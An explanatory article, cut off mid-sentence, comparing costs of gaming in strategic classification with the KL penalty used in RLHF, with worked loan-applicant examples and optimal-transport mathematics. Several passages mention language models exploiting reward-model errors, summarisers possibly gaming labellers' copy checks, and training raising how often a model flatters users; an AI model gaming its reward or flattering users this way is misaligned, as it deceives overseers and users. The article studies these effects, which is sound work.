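# Two ways to price gaming: the cost of moving one agent's features and the cost of changing a whole distribution

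## Classifiers, reward models and what it costs to game them

Strategic classification is a branch of machine learning that studies decision rules whose subjects can see the rule and change the data they submit to it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model by fitting a second model to predict which outputs people will prefer, then adjusting the language model until its outputs score well on that prediction. In both, the score is only a proxy for what people care about, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether an answer is good, and it can rise without any improvement in what it is meant to measure. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their goal.

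Both fields also assign a cost to gaming the score. In strategic classification, the cost depends on how far an individual moves her own features, while in RLHF it usually depends on how much a model's output probabilities have changed since the start of training.

### The loan applicant and the language model

Suppose a bank publishes its rule for granting loans. The rule uses the applicant's features, which are recorded facts about her such as her savings balance and number of credit cards. An applicant who falls just short of approval can borrow from a cousin for a week to raise her balance, or open another card. Either step costs her money, time or favours owed, and she will choose the change that gains her the most after subtracting the cost.

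*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the gaming of classifiers as a game with two moves. One player publishes a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects cases. The other player sees the rule and may change their features before the decision. In the paper's example, a school might want to use the number of books in a child's household to decide admission, because it correlates strongly with success at school. But books are cheap, and parents could buy them without reading them. Hardt and colleagues note that worries about gaming are often the reason for secrecy in credit scoring. Secrecy can fail, though, because rules leak, outsiders can work them out from past decisions, and regulators sometimes require disclosure. What then holds applicants back is the manipulation cost, which Hardt and colleagues write as c(x, y), the cost of changing features x to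 features y.

The second setting is the training of a language model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, began with a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2. They showed people four possible outputs for the same input and asked them to pick the best. They used these choices to fit a reward model, which assigns a number to any output. The number is a proxy reward, which training optimises in place of the human judgement the team wanted. They then used reinforcement learning to shift the language model towards outputs with higher numbers.

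The reward model has learned from a limited range of text, and its scores may mean little outside that range. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which serves as the reference policy. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to every possible output for a given input. The penalty is a weight, β, times the KL divergence (defined below) between the trained policy and the reference policy. It also kept the outputs varied, and in the tasks where labellers judged only the style of a text, the team relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic. The penalty remains in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as a typical part of RLHF, on the grounds that a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

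Some responses to a score are welcome. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, contrasts a person who opens more credit cards without becoming more creditworthy with a student who studies harder to pass an admission threshold and becomes a better candidate. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes gaming from improvement by their effects. Gaming changes the classifier's prediction but not the true quality, while improvement changes both. The same act can be either. Suppose a software company screens applicants by their open-source contributions. An applicant who contributes more has improved if contributing makes people better engineers, but has only gamed the screening if skill leads people to contribute and contributing teaches them nothing. Miller and colleagues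 add that the two words often carry a moral judgement, usually from the standpoint of whoever runs the system. Classical strategic classification avoids having to tell the two apart by assuming that changing features never changes the true label, an assumption that *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) relaxes. Gaming and improvement can also be hard to tell apart in language models. The summarisers that Ziegler and colleagues trained learned to copy whole sentences from the article, and labellers liked the results. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, but some labellers may also have looked for copied sentences as a quick check on accuracy, in which case the model had learned to game that check.

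### One point or a whole distribution

A probability distribution is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that half of the bank's applicants have no savings, a quarter have 1 thousand dollars and a quarter have 10 thousand. These shares are the distribution of savings among applicants. When one applicant changes her balance, everyone else's stays the same, so the distribution shifts visibly only when many applicants make similar changes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, work at the level of the population, whose whole distribution depends on which predictive model an institution deploys.

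A language model is a distribution over outputs. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the probability of a longer output is the product of these. If the first token has probability 0.5 and the second, given the first, has probability 0.2, the two-token text has probability 0.1. Each reply to a prompt is a draw from this distribution. Training changes the probabilities of all possible replies together, and the penalty applies to the whole distribution. So the agent that responds to the score is a point in the first setting and a distribution in the second.

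The reference distribution is the distribution before any gaming. For the bank, it describes the applicants before they learned the rule, and for the language model, it is the reference policy. The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes that have positive probability. For the bank's applicants, the support is balances of $0, $1,000 and $10,000, so a balance of $5,000 is outside it. If a model answers every greeting with "Hello" or "Hi", half the time each, its support is those two words.

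### Measuring a change in probability

Suppose that after the bank publishes its rule, a quarter of the applicants have no savings, half have $1,000 and a quarter still have $10,000. One way to describe the change is with the density ratio, which is each outcome's new probability divided by its reference probability.

| Savings (thousand dollars) | Reference probability | New probability | Density ratio | Natural logarithm of the ratio |
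|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | −0.693 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |

The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of the last column, with the new probabilities as weights. If p is the reference distribution and q the new one,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln( q(x) / p(x) ).

Here that gives 1/4 × (−0.693) + 1/2 × 0.693 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.173 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, since every ratio is 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0, and positive otherwise.

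In one of their experiments, Ziegler and colleagues set a target of 8 nats for continuations 24 tokens long. Since e⁸ is about 3,000, a typical output of a policy at that target is about 3,000 times as probable as it was under the reference. The 8 nats average out to a third of a nat per token, or a factor of about 1.4.

Logarithms allow this spreading because they turn products into sums. Suppose the reference gives the two tokens of the earlier example probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and the trained policy gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The probability of the whole text rises from 0.1 to 0.24, and the logarithm of that ratio, 0.875, is the sum of 0.182 for the first token and 0.693 for the second. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, implementations use this property and usually apply the KL penalty at each token, while the policy receives the reward model's score once, at the end of the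 output.

*The Geometry Behind Diffusion and Flow Matching* (2026), a tutorial, notes that the KL divergence is infinite if the new distribution gives any probability to an outcome outside the support of the reference. One applicant in a hundred with 5 thousand dollars is enough, because the density ratio would then have zero in the denominator. The divergence can stay finite when the new distribution drops an outcome. If a model used to output "Hello" and "Hi" equally often and now always outputs "Hello", the density ratio is 2 on its only output, so the divergence is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Swapping the two distributions makes the divergence infinite, so the order of the arguments matters. The RLHF penalty puts the trained policy first and the reference second.

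### Measuring a distance moved

The other way to describe the change is by how far things had to travel. *Computational Optimal Transport* (Peyré and Cuturi, 2018) compares probability to sand, using Gaspard Monge's eighteenth-century example of a worker who has to shovel one pile into another pile of a given shape with the least effort.

A coupling specifies how much probability goes from each old position to each new one. The amounts leaving each old position must add up to its old probability, and the amounts arriving at each new position must add up to its new probability. Monge's version sent all the probability at one position to a single destination. In 1942 Kantorovich allowed it to be split among several. The bank example requires splitting because some of the applicants with no savings stay where they are and others move.

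For the change in the table, the simplest coupling moves a quarter of all applicants from 0 to 1 and leaves everyone else where they are. Another moves a quarter from 0 to 10 and a quarter from 10 to 1, which is also a coupling because it produces the same final totals. If every thousand dollars of change costs one unit, the first coupling costs 1/4 × 1 = 0.25 per applicant on average and the second costs 1/4 × 10 + 1/4 × 9 = 4.75. The transport cost is the smallest average moving cost over all couplings, here 0.25.

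A Wasserstein distance is a transport cost built from a distance between points, and its order sets how heavily long moves count. Order 1 averages the distances. Order 2 averages their squares and takes the square root. The change in the table is too simple to show the difference, but a second example does. The share with no savings again falls from a half to a quarter, but now the share with 10 thousand dollars rises from a quarter to a half. One plan moves a quarter of the applicants straight from 0 to 10. Another moves a quarter from 0 to 1 and those who were at 1 to 10. Under order 1 the plans tie, at 1/4 × 10 and 1/4 × (1 + 9), so the distance is 2.5. Under order 2 the first plan's average squared distance is 1/4 × 100 = 25, and the second's is 1/4 × (1 + 81) = 20.5. The second is smaller, so the distance is the square root of 20.5, about 4.53.

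This measure still works when applicants move to values that no one held before. If one applicant in a hundred goes from 1 thousand dollars to 5 thousand, the added cost under order 1 is 0.04. Khan and Zhang (2022) point out in *When Optimal Transport Meets Information Geometry* that a Wasserstein distance can be finite even between distributions that have no outcome in common.

### Moving and reweighting

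Suppose the bank had a hundred applicants one month, 50 with no savings, 25 with 1 thousand dollars and 25 with 10 thousand, and the next month the counts were 25, 50 and 25. Perhaps 25 people borrowed from their cousins. Or perhaps no balances changed, and a loan broker who had read the rule sent the bank fewer clients without savings and more with 1 thousand dollars. The bank's records would look the same either way. The applicants who borrowed gamed the rule by moving, which changes where an existing case lies. The broker gamed it by reweighting, which makes outcomes that already occur more or less frequent.

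Changes to a language model's replies can also be described as moving or reweighting. Moving would be adding a line of praise for the user to each reply the model already gives. It is reweighting if the model already flattered its users in one reply out of a hundred and training makes it do so in every second reply.

Yang (2022), in *A Mathematical Framework for Learning Probability Distributions*, illustrates the two views with two bell curves, one centred at −2 and the other at 2. The first can turn into the second by sinking on the left while a new hump rises on the right, or by sliding across. Yang calls the first view "vertical", with the KL divergence as its standard measure, and the second "horizontal", with the Wasserstein distance of order 2 as its standard measure. Hu and Tabak (2026), in *Constrained Density Estimation using Optimal Transport*, use the same two terms. Khan and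 Zhang add that a vertical divergence compares only the heights of the two distributions at each point, so shuffling the labels of the points leaves it unchanged. In the bank example, the KL formula doesn't include the positions 0, 1 and 10, so the shifts towards 1 thousand and 10 thousand dollars both come to 0.173 nats, although the transport cost of the second is ten times as high.

A single applicant can only change her own features, because she has no say in how many people like her apply, whereas a policy in training can shift probability between any outputs it can produce, however far apart they are. We can still compute both costs for either kind of change from the old distribution, the new one and a distance between outcomes, so the mathematics doesn't require either setting to use the cost that is standard in its literature. One cost depends on the distance moved and the other on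 the change in probability, so which gaming strategies have a low cost under each?

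## The cost of moving one agent's features

Hardt and colleagues call the two players in their game Jury and Contestant, which in the loan example are the bank and the applicant. The bank's classifier f assigns each possible set of features +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Economists call this a Stackelberg game because the bank commits to f before the applicant responds. The bank wants its decision to match the true label of the applicant's original features, since raising her balance with borrowed money doesn't make her more likely to repay.

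In the full-information version of the game, the bank knows how common each set of features is, which applicants would repay, and what every change would cost them. In the version meant for machine learning, it knows only the costs and has to learn the rest from labelled examples, which show features before any gaming. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) studies a harder case, in which applicants arrive one at a time and the bank sees their features only after they have changed them. Its algorithms accept everyone in some randomly chosen rounds, so applicants in those rounds have no reason to change anything and the bank sees their original features.

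Most later papers write x′ for the new features, so the cost becomes c(x, x′) and the best response is

Δ(x) = argmax over x′ of [ f(x′) − c(x, x′) ],

meaning the x′ that makes the value in brackets largest. Going from rejection to acceptance raises f from −1 to 1, a gain of 2, and staying put costs nothing. So an applicant whom the bank would accept anyway doesn't move. An applicant whom it would reject looks for the cheapest x′ that it accepts, and moves there if the cost is below 2. If the cost is exactly 2, Hardt and colleagues assume that she stays.

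The number 2 comes only from the choice of labels, and other papers use 1 or a symbol for the value of acceptance. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2021) lets this value differ from person to person and even be negative. Its example is the rules for COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic, when some people with low incomes and no paid leave preferred not to get tested because they feared losing income.

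### One threshold on savings

Suppose the bank lends to anyone with at least 5 thousand dollars in savings, and raising a balance costs one unit per thousand dollars.

| Original savings (thousand dollars) | Cost of reaching 5 | Gain minus cost | Savings after the best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| 2.9 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.9 |
| 3.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 6 | none needed | already accepted | 6 |

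Everyone who starts between 3 and 5 moves to exactly 5, because going further would cost more and gain nothing. The width of this band is the distance whose cost equals the gain. A different cost curve changes the width but not the stopping point. If the cost is the square of the distance, applicants will move at most √2, or 1.41 thousand dollars, so only those who start above 3.59 move. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) suggests that a logarithmic cost, ln(1 + distance), may sometimes be more realistic. With that cost, even an applicant with no savings would move, since reaching 5 costs her ln 6, or 1.79.

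The applicant with 2.9 thousand dollars pays nothing and gets no loan, while the one with 3.1 thousand pays 1.9 and gets one. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, treat this jump as a failure of individual fairness, the requirement that similar people get similar treatment. They prove that the jump occurs with a fixed threshold whenever a change in features always produces a large enough change in the quantity the bank compares with the threshold. To fix this, they draw the threshold at random from a spread-out distribution. Each applicant responds to the threshold drawn, and her expected cost then changes gradually with her features.

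### Families of cost functions

With several features, the applicant also has to choose which ones to change. Suppose the bank gives 3 points for every thousand dollars in savings and 4 points for every thousand in investments, and an applicant is 5 points short.

The Euclidean norm, or straight-line distance, is by far the most common cost, according to *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*. Under this cost, the lowest-cost way to gain points is to change the features in proportion to their weights. The applicant adds 0.6 thousand dollars to her savings and 0.8 thousand to her investments, which gains her 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 points at a cost of √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1.

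Euclidean distance gives every feature the same price and combines their changes independently. A Mahalanobis distance relaxes both assumptions with a matrix of prices. *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation* (2020) uses

c(x, x′) = √( (x − x′)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − x′) ),

where the diagonal entries of S⁻¹ price changes in single features and the other entries price changes in two features at once. With ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, this is the Euclidean distance. If the off-diagonal entries are −0.5, perhaps because the same cousin can lend money for both accounts, the change of 0.6 and 0.8 costs √0.52, or 0.72, instead of 1. If they are +0.5, it costs 1.22. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) uses the same expression without the square root, so that long moves cost disproportionately more.

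The applicant chooses differently under linear costs. Suppose each thousand dollars added to savings costs 1, each thousand added to investments costs 2, and she can only raise features. Savings then add 3 points per unit of cost and investments add 2, so she adds 1.67 thousand dollars to her savings and leaves her investments alone. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) proves that, in general, all the effort goes into the features with the highest ratio of weight to cost. A bank that expects linear costs should look for changes in one or two features, while a bank that expects a Euclidean cost should look for small changes in every feature its rule uses.

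A norm assigns the same cost to moving up and moving down, which is often unrealistic. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) assume that people can worsen their prospects for free but incur a cost to improve them, since going bankrupt is easier than repaying loans. Zuo and Khalili instead make the cost of moving down infinite. With a threshold rule, both assumptions predict the same behaviour, because nobody gains by moving down.

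Hardt and colleagues work mainly with separable costs. In the simplest case every set of features has a price of its own, whatever the route to it, and a move costs the difference in price, or nothing if the new features are cheaper. Going from 50 books in the house to 100 costs the price of 50 books. The general form is

c(x, x′) = max{ 0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x) },

with one function for the destination and another for the start. The total price is what counts, so an applicant can pay for an increase in one feature by lowering another. If savings and investments both cost 1 per thousand dollars, the applicant who is 5 points short can shift 5 thousand dollars from savings to investments. She loses 15 points, gains 20 and pays nothing.

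Hutton and colleagues replace the cost function with a manipulation graph. Each possible set of features is a node, and an edge from x to x′ means that someone with features x can change them to x′. A rejected applicant moves to any neighbouring node that the bank accepts, and stays where she is if there isn't one. Moves along an edge have zero cost, and all other moves are impossible. This suits cases where experts can list the available actions, such as opening or closing a credit card. A cost function can be turned into a graph by drawing an edge wherever the cost is below the gain from acceptance. The number of edges at a node then limits gaming, instead of a distance. They prove that, over a long enough sequence of applicants, any learner's worst-case expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the largest number of edges at any node, even if some available rule would have made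 no mistakes.

### What the cost leaves out

All these costs depend only on where the applicant starts and where she ends up. In the full-information game, Contestant also knows how common every set of features is, but the best-response formula doesn't use that knowledge. Raising a balance from 4 to 5 thousand dollars costs one unit whether half of the applicants already have 5 thousand or none do, and whether the applicant is the only person borrowing from relatives that week or one of a thousand. The formula therefore ignores any effect that applicants have on one another.

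The cost can still differ between people. Sundaram and colleagues distinguish costs that depend only on the change from costs where each person has her own measure of distance. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) considers two groups with linear costs, one group's lower than the other's. A bank that knows the costs can find a rule that classifies either group alone perfectly despite gaming. But the boundary for the group with lower costs has to be at least as strict everywhere as the boundary for the other group, so a single rule for both will generally misjudge someone.

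Hardt and colleagues also assume that the bank knows the cost function. This is reasonable when the cost is interest at a known rate, but not when it is a favour owed to a cousin. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* instead looks for rules that still work when the bank cannot know exactly how applicants will respond.

### Why separable costs make the bank's problem easy

To choose a good rule, the bank has to predict everyone's best response to every rule it might publish. Separable costs simplify this because the responses depend only on the cheapest set of features a rule accepts. If the price of those features is s, an applicant can profitably reach them when s − c₁(x) is less than 2, that is, when c₁(x) is greater than s − 2. Two rules with the same s therefore accept the same people, even if the rules are otherwise different.

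The bank that gives 3 points for savings and 4 for investments gains nothing from weighting them differently, because applicants can shift money between the two for free. It may as well set a threshold on total wealth, and then it only has to decide how high. Suppose it wants to lend to people whose real wealth is above $5,000. If it publishes a threshold of $5,000, people with just over $3,000 will also get loans. If it publishes a threshold of $7,000, people with more than $5,000 will do what it takes to reach it, and the rest won't. The bank gets the outcome it wants by raising the threshold by exactly as much as an applicant is willing to move, which here is $2,000.

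When the bank doesn't know where to set the threshold, the algorithm of Hardt and colleagues tries one threshold for each labelled example, plus rejecting everyone, and keeps the option with the fewest errors after gaming. They prove that, with enough examples, its accuracy will very probably be within any chosen margin of the best any classifier could achieve against the same gaming. The running time grows only polynomially, even when the true pattern would be computationally hard to learn without gaming, because applicants' moves blur the fine detail that would have made it hard.

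The guarantee compares the algorithm only with other rules that face the same gaming. Two applicants with the same c₁ always get the same decision, however else they differ, so if wealth is a weak predictor of repayment, even the best rule will perform poorly.

The same shift appears with linear classifiers. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, the bank raises its pass mark by the highest ratio of weight to cost among the features, multiplied by the most that an applicant will spend. If savings add 3 points per unit of cost, investments add 2, and an applicant will spend at most 2 units, the pass mark rises by 6 points.

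Raising the threshold is expensive for honest applicants. Someone with 6 thousand dollars who would certainly repay needs another thousand to reach a threshold of 7 thousand. Milli and colleagues define the social burden as the average cost deserving applicants would have to pay to be accepted. They prove that, for their one-sided costs, any threshold that is more accurate under gaming than the ordinary one also imposes a higher social burden. They think a bank should usually choose a threshold between the ordinary one and the one that is most accurate under gaming.

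### Why general costs make it hard

Without separability, the lowest-cost accepted point can be different for every applicant, and the problem no longer reduces to choosing a single threshold. Hardt and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal classifier is then NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless many problems believed to be intractable can also be solved efficiently. This is true even when the cost is a metric, meaning a distance that is the same in both directions and never shortened by a detour, and even when the bank knows every true label.

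Their proof uses a metric with only two non-zero values, 1.5 and 2.5. Acceptance is worth 2 to an applicant, so a move that costs 1.5 is worth making and one that costs 2.5 is not, and the population becomes a graph of possible moves. Hardt and colleagues arrange this graph so that accepting certain points admits both deserving and undeserving applicants. The bank can do better than rejecting everybody only by choosing points whose undeserving neighbours overlap as much as possible. Finding such points would require solving 3SAT, the standard logic problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions.

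The theorem rules out efficient algorithms that come very close to the optimum, within a margin that shrinks as the population grows. It doesn't rule out rough approximations, and it is a worst-case result over metrics. Any cost on a finite set of features is the minimum of one or more separable costs. A version of the algorithm handles such minimums, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of separable costs. For the metric in the proof, that number grows in proportion to the population.

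The algorithm doesn't cover norms, the most common costs in the literature, because they are not separable. Sundaram and colleagues fill part of this gap for linear classifiers. The bank can find a good rule efficiently if every applicant values acceptance equally, one norm measures the cost of all changes, and some linear rule classifies everyone correctly after gaming. If applicants value acceptance by arbitrarily different amounts, minimising errors on the examples, the standard method, becomes NP-hard even when the cost is squared Euclidean distance.

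The number of examples the bank needs grows with a version of the VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that the available rules can label in every possible way. With separable costs, this dimension is at most 2, whatever rules the bank considers. With linear rules and one norm for all applicants, it is the number of features plus one. If each applicant has her own norm, it can be infinite with just two features, and then no number of examples is enough in general.

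The algorithm for separable costs can still be useful when the true cost isn't separable. Hardt and colleagues tested it on 7,076 posts, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian review site. They based the cost of changing a post on the revenue the spammer would lose, so removing a web address was expensive and changing the number of words was cheap. They gave the algorithm a distorted version of this cost, while the spammers responded to the true cost, which also included a squared-distance term that no separable cost can represent. The algorithm still beat a standard linear classifier, even with a small amount of gaming. But the spammers were simulated and always gave their best response, so the experiment tests errors in the cost function and the amount of gaming, but not the assumption that people optimise.

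### Do people respond this exactly?

If they did, the data would show it. In the savings example, everyone between 3 and 5 thousand dollars ends up at exactly 5, which leaves a spike at the threshold and an empty stretch below it. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, prove that such a spike and gap appear whenever exact best responses change the distribution at all, if the cost is continuous and increases with distance.

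They then look for the spike in four settings. American lenders commonly required a credit score of 620 for their best rates, but a 2003 dataset shows no spike in scores there. Yelp, the review site, rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, which gives owners a reason to post fake reviews, but there is no spike in ratings at the rounding points. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did show a spike at the pass mark while teachers could nudge their own students over it, and the spike disappeared after the state reformed grading in 2012. In a field experiment in Kenya, an app paid people if it guessed that they had high incomes. Even when participants could see the weights in its formula, they tended to change their behaviour in the direction it rewarded, but by widely varying amounts.

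The credit data is weak evidence because, as Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge, lenders may have used other information and different cutoffs. The Kenyan experiment is the most direct evidence, since the researchers disclosed the rule and observed how individuals responded. The New York case suggests that the standard model works when the people gaming the rule know it and can set the number themselves.

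Two common adjustments don't remove the problem. Letting costs differ between applicants changes who moves, but those who move still stop at the threshold. If applicants only approximately maximise, some will overshoot, but none will make a change that leaves them just short.

The gap also causes trouble for a bank that keeps retraining its classifier on recent applicants. Suppose the threshold is 7 and a few applicants never game. Everyone else who started between 5 and 7 has moved to 7, so only the honest ones remain in between, and most of them would repay. On this data the bank should lower its threshold to 5. Once it does, people with 3 to 5 thousand dollars move up to 5, and the bank has to raise the threshold again. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that if any fraction of applicants, however small, never games, retraining never settles on a threshold.

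In a model called noisy response, each applicant gives an exact best response to a slightly wrong idea of the rule. Take someone with 4 thousand dollars when the true threshold is 5. If she thinks it is 5.5, she overshoots and pays 1.5. If she thinks it is 4.6, she pays 0.6 and the bank still rejects her. If she thinks it is 6.5, she doesn't try. Someone with 5.2 thousand dollars may pay for an increase she doesn't need. Across a population, these errors smooth out the spike and fill the gap, so there are again thresholds at which retraining can settle. Because the noise applies to the target rather than the final move, nobody spends more than acceptance is worth to her.

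The choice of model also affects honest applicants. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that the best threshold under exact best response is at least as high as under any model in a broad class where people never spend more than they stand to gain and never do worse when the threshold falls. A bank that wrongly expects perfect gaming will therefore demand too much of everyone. Noisy response is in this class and leads to a lower threshold, but the support for it comes from proofs and simulated populations, not from fitting the model to the Kenyan data or the credit scores.

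*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people make systematic rather than random errors. It borrows three biases from prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk. Applicants feel losses more strongly than gains. They have only a rough idea of their own starting chances, perhaps in steps of 20 percentage points. They also overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, so that an 80 per cent chance of acceptance feels like about 60 per cent. Applicants guess their chances from past decisions, without seeing the classifier.

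In their experiments, Lv and colleagues multiply losses by 2.25 and count the cost of a change as a loss. With this weighting alone, a gain of 2 in the savings example would justify a cost of only 0.89, so only people with more than 4.11 thousand dollars would move. Adding the other biases can also make people change more than a rational applicant would. A bank that expects rational gaming may therefore raise its threshold to counter gaming that people never attempt and reject some who deserved a loan, or it may approve people who changed more than it expected.

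In both noisy response and the prospect-theory model, the cost still depends only on the applicant's original and final features. Noisy response changes the threshold she aims for, while the prospect-theory model changes how she weighs the cost against her chances of acceptance.

Lv and colleagues compared classifiers trained for rational and for biased applicants. On Adult, an income dataset, the classifier trained for rational applicants was right 78.5 per cent of the time when applicants were rational and 72.4 per cent when they were biased. The classifier trained for biased applicants was right 75.3 per cent of the time when applicants were rational and 81.5 per cent when they were biased. These figures show how much accuracy a classifier can lose when its model of applicants is wrong. They don't show which model is right, because Lv and colleagues simulated the biased applicants using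 the same kinds of bias that the second classifier was built to expect. To test the models, a lender would need records of people's features before and after they responded to a rule. Lv and colleagues give a statistical method for estimating the strength of each bias from such records.

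## From individual moves to optimal transport of a population

An applicant's manipulation cost depends only on her own features, while the bank sees a change in the whole distribution of applicants. If everyone responds independently, the applicants' costs add up to the transport cost between the old distribution and the new one.

### Adding up the best responses

Four applicants face the bank's $5,000 threshold. Raising a balance costs one unit per $1,000, and the score f is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection.

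| Original savings | Savings after the best response | Score | Cost | Score minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3.5 | 5 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 4.5 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The average score is 0.5, the average cost is 0.5, and the average payoff is therefore 0.

Now imagine a planner who chooses a destination for every applicant and wants the highest total payoff. No applicant's payoff depends on what the others do, so the planner can't improve on letting each of them choose for herself. The planner can also split the problem into two stages. The first is to fix an end distribution Q. Every plan that turns the original distribution P into Q produces the same average score, because the score depends only on where applicants end up. The best of these plans is therefore the one with the lowest average moving cost, and that lowest cost is the transport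 cost T(P, Q). The second stage is to pick the Q with the highest average score after subtracting T(P, Q). Since both ways of planning reach the same maximum,

average over P of max over x′ of [ f(x′) − c(x, x′) ] = max over Q of [ average of f under Q − T(P, Q) ].

In the example, the best Q puts one applicant at 1, two at 5 and one at 6, and the right-hand side is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The RLHF objective has the same form as the right-hand side, with the reward in place of f and the weighted KL divergence in place of T(P, Q).

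The applicants' own choices form an optimal coupling of P and Q. Suppose another plan reached the same Q at a lower total cost. The total score would be the same, so the total payoff would be higher, and at least one applicant would do better than with her best response, which is impossible. For example, sending the applicant at 4.5 to 6 and the applicant at 6 down to 5 produces the same four balances, but at a total cost of 4 instead of 2. Blanchet and Carlier (2012), in *Optimal transport and Cournot-Nash equilibria*, prove the same result for games with a continuum of players, where no single player can affect the others.

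Tsirtsis, Tabibian and colleagues (2019) use this connection in *Optimal Decision Making Under Strategic Behavior* to predict how a population responds to a decision rule. They solve for the share of people who go from each starting set of features to each possible final set. The shares from each starting set must add up to its original probability, but the totals at the destinations are unconstrained. Those totals are the new distribution, which the applicants' choices determine.

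In one example from Tsirtsis and colleagues, people belong to groups A, B and C, which make up 10, 40 and 50 per cent of the population and have repayment probabilities of 1, 0.7 and 0.4. Moving from B to A costs 0.3, moving from C to B costs 0.3, and moving from C to A costs 1.2. They assume that people who change groups become as likely to repay as their new group, so the bank wants to encourage such moves. Its best rule accepts everyone in A, accepts people in B with probability 0.7 and rejects everyone in C. People in C then do best by moving to B, where their expected payoff is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. People in B expect 0.7 whether they stay or move to A, and the model breaks ties in favour of the group with the higher repayment probability, so they move.

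Half of the population ends up in A and half in B, at an average cost of 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.27. The end distribution would be the same if people in B stayed there and four-fifths of those in C moved directly to A, but the average cost would be 0.51. If a loan costs the bank 0.1, its average profit is 0.66, compared with 0.63 under the best rule that never randomises. Rejecting some people in B raises the bank's profit because it gives the rest a reason to move up. The population's response to any given rule is easy to compute, but Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that finding the bank's best rule is NP-hard in general.

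### Why the KL divergence is different

A cost on a whole distribution can therefore be just a sum of costs on individuals. The two ways of pricing gaming differ in whether the cost depends on distance or on the density ratio.

We can see this by letting more people make the same move. In the earlier example, half of the bank's applicants had no savings, a quarter had 1 thousand dollars and a quarter had 10 thousand. If one applicant in a hundred goes from 0 to 1 thousand dollars, the transport cost is 0.01 and the KL divergence is 0.0003 nats. If 25 in a hundred do, the transport cost is 25 times as large, at 0.25, but the KL divergence is about 580 times as large, at 0.173 nats. Each applicant's contribution to the transport cost depends only on how far she moves, but the density ratio at 1 thousand dollars also depends on how many others move there, so no fixed amount per applicant can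 reproduce the KL divergence.

### A price, a cap and a shared budget

There are also several ways to limit how far a population moves. So far, each agent has incurred a cost for each unit of distance. A cap instead lets every agent move up to a certain distance at no cost, but no further. An average budget limits the average distance across the population, so some agents can move far as long as others stay close to where they started.

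Suppose that ten agents each stand 2 units short of a threshold, and acceptance is worth 2 to each of them.

| Limit on movement | Number who pass |
|---|---|
| Price of 0.9 per unit | 10 |
| Price of 1.1 per unit | 0 |
| Cap of 1 unit for each agent | 0 |
| Cap of 2 units for each agent | 10 |
| Average budget of 1 unit | 5 |

With an average budget of 1, the ten identical agents have 10 units in total, enough to take five of them across. An average budget therefore treats identical agents differently, unlike prices and caps. It suits cases where one person controls the whole group, such as a loan broker with $10,000 to distribute among ten clients.

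An average budget of 1 restricts the new distribution to those within an order-1 Wasserstein distance of 1 from the old one. A budget of 1 on the order-2 distance limits the average squared move, so each agent who crosses uses 4 of the 10 available units and only two of the ten can pass. In a large population, the share who can pass under order p is (1/2)ᵖ, which is a half for order 1, a quarter for order 2 and about one in a thousand for order 10. As the order grows, this share approaches zero, which is the result when each agent's move is capped at 1. Such a cap corresponds to a limit on the Wasserstein distance of infinite order, which is the largest distance anyone has to move under the best coupling.

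The order also determines how evenly the broker should spread a budget when the score is graded instead of yes or no. Suppose that half of the clients gain 3 points per unit moved and the other half gain 1. With an average budget of 1 and order 1, the broker moves only the clients who gain 3, by 2 units each, and raises the average score by 3. Under order 2, he moves them 1.34 units and the others 0.45, for an average gain of 2.24. With a cap of 1 per client, he moves everybody 1 unit, and the average gain is 2.

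A price and an average budget are closely related. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, study an opponent who shifts the distribution of data to make a model's predictions as bad as possible. If the opponent's budget is B in a Wasserstein distance of finite order p, the highest average loss he can cause equals

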